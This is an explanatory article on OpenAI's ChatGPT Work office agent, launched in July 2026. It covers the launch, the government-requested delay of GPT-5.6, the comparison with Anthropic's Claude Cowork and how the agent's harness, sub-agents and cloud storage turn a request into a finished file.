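# ChatGPT Work, the agent OpenAI launched in July 2026 to compete with Anthropic

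## What did OpenAI launch in July 2026?

ChatGPT Work is an AI agent for office work. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched it on 9 July 2026 as a mode of ChatGPT alongside ordinary Chat. The user describes a result, such as a budget analysis or a slide deck. The agent collects material from the user's files and connected apps, works through the job in smaller steps, for hours if necessary, and returns a finished document, spreadsheet, presentation or website. OpenAI announced it in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) and on the same day released GPT-5.6, the family of models that ran it.

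Reuters covered the launch that Thursday in *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies*, describing ChatGPT Work as a "direct answer" to Claude Cowork, the office agent Anthropic had launched in January. Other outlets reprinted or rewrote the story. In Pakistan, Geo News put the rivalry more mildly in *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026), saying the new product "comes months after" Anthropic's push into the business market. Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, also picked up the story, and on 19 July the financial site Finance.ua ran it as *OpenAI представив нового ШІ-агента для конкуренції з Anthropic* (2026), or "OpenAI unveils new AI agent to compete with Anthropic", crediting Ukrinform and linking to Reuters.

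The rivalry in that headline is Reuters' interpretation of the launch. OpenAI did not name Anthropic when it announced ChatGPT Work, but its second post that day, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), compared the new models with Anthropic's test by test.

### What an agent is

Here, a model is a trained program that reads text or images and produces text in reply. It cannot open a spreadsheet or send an email on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs the actions it requests, returns the results and keeps track of the task. An agent is a model that uses a harness to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, the model requests a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents, and the model reads them and picks its next action. This cycle repeats until the model marks the job as done.

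People in the industry use the word "agent" more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison, who complained that the term is notoriously vague, recorded a definition from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Introducing Operator* (2025): agents are "AI systems that can do work for you independently." This describes what the customer gets but leaves out the model and the harness, and a company can change one while keeping the other. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, ran on a model with a different name, which OpenAI introduced in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). ChatGPT Work started on GPT-5.6, with a harness built on the technology of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It now runs on GPT-6, according to OpenAI's current product page, *ChatGPT Work*.

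ChatGPT Work carries out the steps between request and result that a chatbot leaves to the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a marketing campaign pastes in customer research, copies the useful parts of the reply into a document, and comes back with the next question. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, ChatGPT Work does the same job from a single request. It turns the customer research into a campaign brief, uses the brief to create marketing materials, and adapts those materials for different markets. It carries the context from each stage into the next, so the user doesn't have to explain the campaign again.

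The user can still follow the agent's progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve important actions. But the user now checks the steps instead of doing them, and a misreading of the research at the first stage can end up in every advertisement. OpenAI advised newcomers to start with a task they already know well, such as explaining why a month's spending differed from the budget. This is sensible, since a person who knows what the answer should look like is most likely to notice a wrong one.

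### What else came out that day

OpenAI released several things alongside ChatGPT Work:

- GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the largest and most capable, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The number marks the generation and the names mark the tiers, so OpenAI can update one tier without the others. A setting called "ultra" puts four agents to work in parallel on one demanding job by default.
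- A new desktop app for Mac and Windows took in the separate Codex app, so that Chat, Work and Codex now share one program. It has its own built-in browser, and through it the agent can use the files and applications on the user's computer. OpenAI renamed the previous desktop app ChatGPT Classic.
- Sites, which OpenAI opened as a public beta, lets a user turn work into an interactive web page or small web app, such as a project tracker or a live dashboard, and share it by link with colleagues or with anyone.

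OpenAI also announced that it would shut down Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in, which was less than nine months old. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, had described its launch on 21 October 2025 as an attempt to make ChatGPT the starting point for going online. OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice. In a help article, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and told people to export their bookmarks before then, because neither bookmarks nor browsing history would transfer automatically.

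OpenAI moved its work on browsing by agents into the new desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) treated the closure as a reshuffle more than a retreat, which seems right, since OpenAI abandoned only the idea that people would switch browsers to get an agent.

### Why the US government wanted GPT-5.6 delayed

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks at the request of the Trump administration, which was concerned about the newest models' ability to find flaws in software. That ability is as useful to attackers as it is to the programmers who must repair the flaws. Holmberg (2026) explained in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that American officials worried foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit such flaws.

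The request came during an unsettled month. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The agencies had not yet built the scheme when the next models were ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls instead to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

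About two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. Axios, which reported the request in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

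OpenAI's own tests support part of that description. In its 26 June preview announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that Sol performed about as well as an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, on a test of turning software flaws into attacks. Sol also found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level of its internal risk scale, which by the company's own standard made it safe enough to release with safeguards. OpenAI cautioned that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

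*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the preview went to around 20 organisations, whose names OpenAI did not publish. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI complied with the process but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

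Accounts of how the delay ended partly conflict. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and late that night OpenAI announced a public release for Thursday. A White House official then rejected the phrase "green light," saying in a statement that Axios added to *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that the June order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

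The official was formally right, and OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as something more. There is some evidence that OpenAI was not acting purely under pressure, since Axios' source said it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Critics were more concerned with the lack of rules than with OpenAI's motives. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan's article reported both remarks before the release. The matter ended quickly, but these objections remain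 unanswered because neither the government nor OpenAI published the criteria by which GPT-5.6 became acceptable.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but Axios's report, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), doesn't list them. OpenAI said that the cybersecurity safeguards in Sol, the released model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. These safeguards, which may or may not have come out of the talks, will be noticeable to ordinary users because they also stop some harmless requests. OpenAI added an option to retry those requests with a less capable model.

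### OpenAI's earlier agents

ChatGPT Work followed a year and a half of attempts at the same idea. OpenAI presented the first, Operator, in *Introducing Operator* (2025) on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to its Pro plan. Operator used its own browser, viewing web pages as a person would and typing, clicking and scrolling to complete tasks. In February 2025 OpenAI introduced deep research, which spent many minutes searching and reading on the web and then wrote a report with references. Deep research could not fill in a form, and Operator was not built for long research. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI combined the two as ChatGPT agent, a mode that users chose from a menu inside ChatGPT.

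OpenAI developed Codex separately and released it in May 2025 as an agent for programmers that could read a body of code, change it and run tests on the result. Atlas followed in October with its own agent mode, but reviewers at Ars Technica found that its automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. The site's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalls that complaint, since OpenAI now promises that ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours.

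OpenAI launched Workspace Agents, the last predecessor of ChatGPT Work, for organisations in April 2026. A team describes a routine job, ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent, and colleagues share that agent in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI said its own accounting team built one to prepare parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations. The agents ran on Codex in the cloud, so they could keep working after everyone had gone home. In that respect they were the closest to ChatGPT Work. But a team has to set up a workspace agent in advance for a recurring process, whereas anyone can give ChatGPT Work a new job without building anything first.

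By then OpenAI had a chatbot, a coding agent, a browser and a set of team agents that overlapped considerably, and its leaders had come to see this as a problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop 'Superapp' Push*, Altman declared an internal "code red" in late 2025, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, told staff in a memo that fragmentation was slowing them down. The Wall Street Journal reported in March on a plan to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop program. The July launch carried out most of that plan, and ChatGPT Work was the part meant for people who do not write code.

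ChatGPT Work is built on a coding tool because writing and running programs is useful for office work too. The agent can use code to calculate a forecast, clean up a table or generate a slide deck, and the user never has to see it. Ty Geri, the product manager for ChatGPT Work, told Reuters that the model's ability to code could be applied to problems in every industry.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, and that more than 1 million people used it for work outside software development. The company presented this as evidence that the technology could support a wider range of tasks.

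The figures are reasonable evidence of demand. If both counts cover the same period, about one in five users relied on a tool made for programmers for other kinds of work, even though its interface was not designed for them. But OpenAI described only the larger number as weekly, and it did not explain what counts as work outside software. The million might include a programmer who once asked Codex to tidy up a spreadsheet. The numbers also measure only use, not the quality of the results.

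Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers got ChatGPT Work first on the web and phones, with Plus and Business due to follow within days. The new desktop app for Mac and Windows brought it to every plan worldwide at once, including Free. Users on Free and Go, a low-cost plan, got the Terra model, while those on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise could choose among all three model sizes.

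## What is Claude Cowork, and how far is ChatGPT Work an answer to it?

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, almost six months before ChatGPT Work. It built Cowork on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but they soon "began using it for almost everything else," according to its launch post, *Cowork* (2026). Cowork was Anthropic's attempt to offer the same agent to people who don't program.

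Willison (2026) had already reached a similar view in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*. He regarded Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because it can do almost any job on a computer by running code and typed commands, at least for someone who knows how to ask. He thought it needed a different interface.

At first, only subscribers to Max, Anthropic's expensive individual plan, could use Cowork, and only on a Mac. Anthropic extended it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later, to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, and to Windows on 10 February.

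### How a Cowork task runs

The user chooses a folder on their computer, and Claude, Anthropic's model, can then read, edit and create files in it. Claude cannot access other folders or services unless the user allows it. Anthropic suggested everyday jobs, such as renaming and sorting the files in a cluttered downloads folder or turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.

Anthropic's tutorial *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, which dates from when Cowork ran only on the desktop, describes how Cowork handles a task. The user describes the result they want, and Claude asks questions if the goal is unclear. Claude then writes a plan in a sidebar and works through it using the user's files, connected services and the web. It checks its output and leaves the finished files in the user's folder with a summary of what it did. If a job has independent parts, such as researching five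 companies, Claude works on them at the same time.

Cowork asks for approval only before consequential actions, such as sending an email, posting a message or changing a file outside the working folder, and the user can interrupt it at any point. It has more freedom within the folder. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete local files if told to, and that it might misread an instruction. For someone worried about losing files, the choice of folder therefore matters at least as much as the approval prompts.

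At first, Cowork carried out its actions on the user's own computer, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one), according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The model itself ran on Anthropic's servers, and Toback's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does* describes a problem he had with that arrangement in February. He gave Cowork a PDF receipt and asked for a cover sheet that he normally made by hand. Cowork wrote a script, hit an error, fixed it and delivered the files without Toback seeing the code. Then his internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes and the app froze. Restarting the computer did not help, and he could not continue the session on another machine.

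### Plugins and the fall in software shares

On 30 January Anthropic added plugins to Cowork, installable packages that adapt the agent to one kind of job. A plugin can contain skills (written instructions for a type of work), connectors to outside services, shortcut commands and sub-agents, which are extra runs of the model that handle part of a task. A sales plugin, for example, could connect Claude to a company's customer database and teach it how that company follows up calls. Alongside *Customize Cowork with plugins*, Anthropic released 11 plugins built by its own staff for areas including legal, sales, marketing, finance and data work. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance.

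The following Tuesday, 3 February, shares in companies that sell legal research, business data and office software fell sharply in Europe and the United States. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and Reuters News, was down nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13% and FactSet 10.5%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.84%.

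According to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), Thomson Reuters fell a record 16% on Tuesday, and NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell between 8% and 11% in Japan as the selling reached Asia overnight.

Reuters described the plugins on the second day as "one trigger" for the sell-off, which fits the dates better than some investors' view that Anthropic was the main culprit. The Edge Singapore reported that a large fund of American software shares fell 4.6% on the Tuesday, its sixth daily loss in a row, after dropping 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. The run of losses so began on 27 January, three days before the plugins came out. The German software company SAP had also lost around $40 billion in market value a week earlier after a disappointing forecast for its cloud business. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributed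 the wider sell-off to fears about coding tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Analysts offered several reasons why an office agent might hurt these companies. Jonathan McMullan of Schroders said that AI lets businesses do more with fewer staff, which threatens software companies that charge per user. Toby Ogg of JP Morgan said investors were worrying about growth well beyond the usual three-year forecasts, and cited the risk that customers would build their own tools. Morningstar argued in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* that the company's software for automating legal work was more at risk than its database. This seems right, since a plugin that reviews contracts does not include Westlaw's archive.

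Others thought the market had reacted before the facts were clear. "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later," said Mike Archibald of AGF Investments. Anthropic's release partly supports this view. The plugins were files of instructions and connections that anyone could download and edit. They came with no new model, although Reuters referred at one point to a new legal AI "model".

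Early use of Cowork was modest too. In April, Anthropic wrote in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* that legal, finance and marketing teams were giving Claude the tasks around their core work, such as project updates and slide decks, rather than the core work itself. Investors may still prove right about what agents will eventually do to these businesses, but Cowork had not replaced legal software when they reacted.

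Anthropic also partnered with some of the companies that investors thought it would hurt. On 24 February, three weeks after LegalZoom lost a fifth of its value in a day, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to LegalZoom, Docusign and Gmail. Bousquette (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*, quoted Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for businesses, calling Cowork "sort of a front door for work." In that role, Cowork would leave the older software in place, but customers might reach it through Claude and seldom open it directly.

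### Microsoft's version runs on Claude

On 9 March, Microsoft announced its own office agent, Copilot Cowork, which it had built with Anthropic. Microsoft's shares had by then fallen by more than 14% since Claude Cowork's debut. Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported that the agent used Anthropic's Claude model and the same harness as Claude Cowork.

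Copilot Cowork differed from Claude Cowork mainly in where it ran. It worked inside a customer's own section of Microsoft's cloud, where it could draw on company emails, files and meetings under the data protection the customer already had, while Claude Cowork still ran on the user's computer. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, described the fact that Microsoft's version didn't run locally as "a feature, not a bug." He called Anthropic's product "a fantastic tool" but said it had limitations in a large company.

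Microsoft released Copilot Cowork worldwide on 16 June. According to *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026), it ran on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Customers in a testing programme could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Microsoft planned a cheaper model of its own. One of OpenAI's largest backers was therefore selling an office agent based on Anthropic's technology three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work.

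### Why both companies wanted business customers

Anthropic made Claude Cowork generally available on all paid plans on 9 April and added controls for companies. Administrators could decide which groups of employees had access, set a budget for each team and monitor usage. They could also let the agent read from a connected service but not write to it. Logs recorded which files the agent had read or changed, and whether a person had approved each action. A company's security department is unlikely to approve an agent without these features.

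On the same day, OpenAI introduced a cheaper Pro plan for heavy users of Codex. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI target big businesses with enterprise-grade controls and lower pricing* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller said the two companies had realised that "they need to win in the enterprise," meaning among large organisations.

The reason was mostly money. Reuters reported in July that selling to businesses was more lucrative than selling to consumers and that both companies were preparing for possible public share offerings. Going public would open their accounts to investors, who would presumably value contracts covering hundreds of employees more than individual subscriptions that people can cancel after a month. The February sell-off had also roughly shown which companies investors thought could lose revenue to an office agent.

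OpenAI and Anthropic were even selling to some of the same customers. Anthropic's April post described how Zapier, which makes software for linking apps, had connected Cowork to its staff database, Slack and the project tracker Jira to find engineering bottlenecks. Three months later OpenAI quoted Zapier's head of enterprise marketing, who had used ChatGPT Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and find missed follow-ups.

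### The two agents in July 2026

According to its release notes, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and phones on 7 July, two days before OpenAI's launch. Until then, closing the laptop stopped the work. Users had been able to send the agent instructions from a phone since March, but their computer still had to do the work. In the new version, sessions ran on Anthropic's servers and continued with the laptop closed, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* describes.

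This was a beta that Anthropic planned to roll out over several weeks, starting with Max subscribers. Many paying customers were therefore still using the desktop version when ChatGPT Work came out. The table covers both versions.

| | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent behind it | Claude Code | Codex |
| Where tasks ran | Anthropic's servers by default in the new beta, otherwise the user's computer | OpenAI's servers from the web or a phone; the user's computer from the desktop app |
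| Local files | Folders the user had connected, through the desktop app | Through the desktop app, with the user's permission |
| Outputs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and interactive pages such as dashboards | Documents, spreadsheets, slides, and websites or small web apps to share by link |
| Scheduling | Repeated or on demand; no device needed in the beta | Once, repeatedly, when an event occurred, or to watch for changes |
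| Switching devices | Beta sessions were available on desktop, web and phone | Web and phone tasks did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop tasks stayed on one computer |

The products were most alike in what they produced. Both companies used a similar example, an explanation of why spending differed from the budget. Both agents could also operate ordinary programs on the user's computer by clicking and typing, which Cowork had been able to do since March.

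Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work differed more in how a job moved between devices. Someone with the Cowork beta could start a task at a desk, answer Claude's question from a phone and collect the result on either device. OpenAI had in effect launched two agents under one name. Its *ChatGPT Work and Codex* now calls them Work Cloud and Work Local. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, said OpenAI's first help text on the split sounded "more like a critic's scathing review" than a guide to using the app. Willison (2026) found the difference between the phone and desktop versions "spectacularly unintuitive" and described Work on the desktop as "effectively a less intimidating skin on top of Codex."

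OpenAI's scheduling was more flexible. ChatGPT Work could start a job in response to an event, such as the arrival of emailed feedback on a presentation, whereas Anthropic described tasks that ran at set times or when the user started them.

Both companies' agents still needed a running computer for tasks that used local files. Thurrott's *Claude Cowork is Now Available on Mobile and Web for Max Subscribers* reported that the desktop app had to stay open for such tasks in the Cowork beta, and OpenAI gives the same instruction in its guide to scheduled tasks. A task that needed only email and online documents could run overnight with the user's devices switched off.

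### Was OpenAI copying?

The order of release makes the accusation easy to understand. Anthropic had taken a coding agent that people were already using for other things, given it a simpler interface and placed it beside ordinary chat. OpenAI did the same six months later, gave its product a very similar name and offered much the same explanation, that people were using Codex outside software development. Reuters called the product a "direct answer," and The Information called it a "Claude Cowork Competitor" in a headline listed by The AI Daily Brief. By then the design was becoming a product category. Foley reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described Cowork in June as a "form factor" for agents, meaning a general design that could work with different companies' models.

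Some of the similarities are weak evidence that ChatGPT Work is an answer to Cowork. Both agents use skills, for example, but Anthropic had published its skills format as an open standard in December 2025 so that skills would work on other companies' platforms. And any company with a good coding agent could see that customers were using the agent for spreadsheets.

The evidence usually cited on OpenAI's side dates from after Cowork appeared. OpenAI's count of people using Codex for work other than software is from July 2026 and does not show how many were doing so before Cowork. Workspace Agents were released in April, also after Cowork, but they ran in the cloud, which Cowork could not do until July. This shows that OpenAI was not simply following Anthropic's design.

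Older evidence is more useful, and it shows that OpenAI was already working on office tasks when Anthropic released Cowork. ChatGPT agent came out half a year before Cowork. On the day of Cowork's release, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) cited a Wired report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and presentations from past jobs to test its agents. The editor's introduction to Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, treats ChatGPT Work as a late stage in work that began with ChatGPT's first plugins in 2023.

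OpenAI did not need Anthropic for the idea of an office agent or the technology to build one. Cowork more plausibly influenced the packaging. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's plan for a single desktop program in March, two months after Cowork's release, while investors were still reacting to the fall in software shares. But the timing is only suggestive, because OpenAI's leaders had been worried about their scattered products since late 2025.

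ChatGPT Work can fairly be called an answer to Claude Cowork if that means a competing product for the same buyers. OpenAI officials encouraged that reading when they told Reuters that the new products would be cheaper and more widely available than rivals' products. It is harder to argue from the dates alone that OpenAI copied Cowork, because the same argument would mean that Anthropic copied OpenAI when it moved Cowork to the cloud three months after Workspace Agents.

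## How does ChatGPT Work turn a request into a finished file?

ChatGPT Work makes a file by repeating a cycle in which the model requests actions and the harness carries them out. How well this works for office tasks depends a good deal on what the model receives at the start, where the files are stored, and what remains when the task ends.

OpenAI has documented only part of how ChatGPT Work turns a request into a finished file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written from inside the company, explains the Codex harness, but it covers the version for programmers and came out six months before ChatGPT Work. Much of the rest comes from Shlok, who spent several days probing Work with help from Codex and published his reconstruction in the newsletter Latent Space in August 2026. An outsider can check details such as the size of a disk or the name of a folder fairly reliably, but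 it is harder to establish why OpenAI set things up that way.

### The request

Suppose a department spent $436,000 in September, 9% over its $400,000 budget. Its manager needs a month-end report explaining why. She has a spreadsheet of the figures and a Slack channel where her team discussed the spending.

| Budget line | Budget | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $250,000 | $251,000 | +$1,000 |
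| Contractors | $60,000 | $84,000 | +$24,000 |
| Software | $50,000 | $65,000 | +$15,000 |
| Travel | $40,000 | $36,000 | −$4,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $436,000 | +$36,000 |

If she only wanted to know which line was furthest over budget, ordinary Chat would do. *ChatGPT Work for finance teams* (2026), a guide from OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, similarly recommends Chat for finding the three biggest drivers in a variance report five minutes before a meeting, and Work for comparing several sources and building a file from them.

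A good request describes the result and leaves most of the steps to the agent. *Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026) recommends giving the agent the goal, the sources to trust, any constraints, the format and the standard for review. The manager might ask for a two-page Word document on the largest differences, based only on the September spreadsheet and the Slack channel, with a source for every figure.

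In its sample finance request, OpenAI also tells Work not to change the source files and asks for a separate list of unresolved items that states what is missing and what can't yet be concluded. The manager would benefit from asking for the same kind of list, because a model told to explain every difference may otherwise fill a gap in the evidence with a plausible guess.

### What the model receives at the start

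The model does not see her request by itself. The harness first builds a prompt, the full text that the model works from. In Codex, according to Bolin, the prompt is a list of items, and each item has a role that tells the model how much weight to give it. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). The opening list includes:

- general instructions written for that particular model
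- descriptions of the tools the model can request
- a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission
- any standing instructions from the user
- the current working folder.

The user's request comes last.

Besides building the prompt, the harness exposes tools, manages their execution and carries state from one interaction to the next, according to AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), which is based on a talk by Dominik Kundel. Shlok reports that Work inherits Codex's harness, models and sub-agents.

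Work then adds information ChatGPT already has about the user, including a summary of recent tasks and a profile built from past conversations. The manager's task might therefore begin with a line about the August report she made a month earlier, but the agent would still have to look up the contents of her Slack channel.

### The loop

Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. For this job, the plan might be to read the spreadsheet, calculate the differences, search the messages for reasons, write the document and check it.

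After each reading of the prompt, the model produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The September report might go like this:

1. The model requests a command that lists the sheets and columns in the workbook, and the harness returns the list.
2. The model writes a short program to subtract budget from actual spending. The output shows contractors $24,000 over and software $15,000 over.
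3. A Slack search for "contractor" turns up a message from a colleague, who explains that two contractors stayed on because a product launch slipped.
4. Another search finds a $15,000 invoice for an annual software licence. Nobody in the channel discusses whether it was in the September budget.
5. The model writes the document using code, compares its totals with the spreadsheet and tells the manager that the report is ready.

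Because a program does the subtraction, an arithmetic slip is less likely than a mistake about which column to subtract.

The message in the last step ends what Bolin calls a turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. It can also end with a question, for instance if two sheets in the workbook both look like the final September figures.

The prompt grows with each step because every result stays in it. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The hundredth step then sends 100,000 tokens, not counting the opening instructions, and all hundred steps together send 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which would make long tasks very expensive.

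OpenAI avoids most of that processing with prompt caching. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation and process only the new text. In the example, the new text totals about 100,000 tokens across the whole task. If anything near the beginning changes, such as the list of tools, the server can no longer reuse the computation for what follows. So when a user changes a permission mid-conversation, Codex adds a message at the end where possible instead of editing the earlier text.

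Even with caching, a model's context window limits how much it can take in at once. According to OpenAI, the default window for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models available in Work, was 500,000 tokens in early December 2026. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of what came before.

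Compaction helps an agent keep working for hours by shortening the record of its earlier work, but the shorter record leaves out some details. A user who gave an important instruction at the start of a long job may want to check that the finished file still follows it.

### Sub-agents

Four budget lines are too little work to divide, but if the manager had to explain spending in 20 departments, the main agent could start a sub-agent for each one. Each sub-agent would use the parent conversation's tools to read its department's figures and messages, then return a summary for the main agent to combine with the others.

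This can save time because the sub-agents work in parallel, and it keeps clutter out of the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents* uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under intermediate output. A related problem is "context rot", in which a model performs worse as a conversation fills up with less relevant detail. Slack messages from twenty departments could cause both problems.

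At most settings, ChatGPT uses sub-agents only if the user asks for them. At the Ultra setting, according to OpenAI, it can delegate without being asked if parallel work would make the job noticeably faster or better. Running sub-agents uses more of the user's allowance. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit the same code at the same time can interfere with each other. The same would presumably be true of two agents rewriting one report.

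The arrangement also makes some errors harder to catch. The main agent works from the sub-agents' summaries, so if a sub-agent misreads a message, the main agent may never read the original. In a web browser, the user can follow what the sub-agents are doing but has no control for stopping or redirecting just one of them.

### Corrections and the finished file

The user can step in before the agent finishes. In one of Stegall's demonstrations, Work is compiling a daily brief from a calendar, email and Slack when the user asks it to put the top three priorities first. A correction sent after a turn ends starts a new turn, and the harness sends the new message along with the earlier conversation. The agent can then edit the existing document without starting again.

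The manager reads the September draft and sees that it treats the software licence as overspending. She knows that the budget lists the $15,000 in October, so the department paid a month early. She tells the agent to show it as a timing difference. The revised report attributes $15,000 of the $36,000 to early payment and leaves $21,000 of overspending, about 5% of the budget. Her correction changes the report's main message, and the agent could not have made it from the sources she provided.

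The user still has to check the rest. In OpenAI's finance demonstration, the user asks Work to show how it calculated a $1.9 million variance and to identify the exact spreadsheet cells, then opens the source. This works better for checking numbers than explanations. For example, the cells can confirm that contractors cost $24,000 more than planned, but not that the delayed launch accounts for the whole overrun.

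Documents, spreadsheets and slides open in interactive viewers within ChatGPT. Once the manager is happy with the report, she can have Work save the method as a skill, with the template, the section order and her rule about timing differences. OpenAI Academy recommends keeping current figures out of the skill because they will be different next month.

### The computer in the cloud

When someone uses Work on the web or a phone, the agent runs its commands on a computer in OpenAI's cloud. Shlok describes it as a microVM, a small virtual machine, and reports that Pro subscribers get 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk, while Plus subscribers get 14 GB of memory. The September budget would need almost none of that, but someone analysing years of transactions might notice the difference in memory.

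The virtual machine does not stay on permanently, so OpenAI copies the working files to lasting storage. When the user returns, it restores them onto a virtual machine, which may be a different one each time.

Each task gets its own working directory, a folder where the agent can install software, write scripts and keep databases. The manager's directory would hold a copy of the spreadsheet, the program that calculated the differences and the draft report. Ordinary Chat, by contrast, starts every conversation with an empty file system that no other conversation can reach, according to Willison's *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026).

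Willison had 171 of these folders by the end of August. As far as he could tell, all his running tasks shared the same storage, so an edit made in one was immediately visible in the others. Shlok reports that an agent will search and change another task's folder only if the user explicitly tells it to.

The two descriptions are compatible because the agent can reach the other folders but normally leaves them alone. For a consultant with two competing clients, separate tasks in one account are therefore not a secure barrier between the clients' files.

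The folders are also a poor place to keep anything important. According to Shlok, their names are meaningless strings of characters, nothing readable links them to particular conversations, and OpenAI has not promised to keep them for any particular length of time.

### What the next task knows

In November the manager starts a new task for the October report. ChatGPT Work needs to take the licence into account, because October's budget still contains $15,000 that the department spent in September. Otherwise, the report will show a saving that isn't real.

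The new task does not simply open the old folder and read on. It gets its information about earlier work through ChatGPT's own services, which Shlok pieced together in August:

| Source | What the new task can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tasks | A compressed summary of tasks and files, supplied at the start | Leaves out most of the detail |
| Personal Context | Relevant excerpts from past Chat and Work conversations, when the agent asks for them | The agent cannot browse the full transcripts |
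| Library | Files saved from earlier conversations | The agent can reach them only through special tools |
| Memory profile | A running description of the user | The agent can use it but not edit it |
| Project | Standing instructions, summaries of related conversations and copies of the project's files | Applies to tasks started inside that project |

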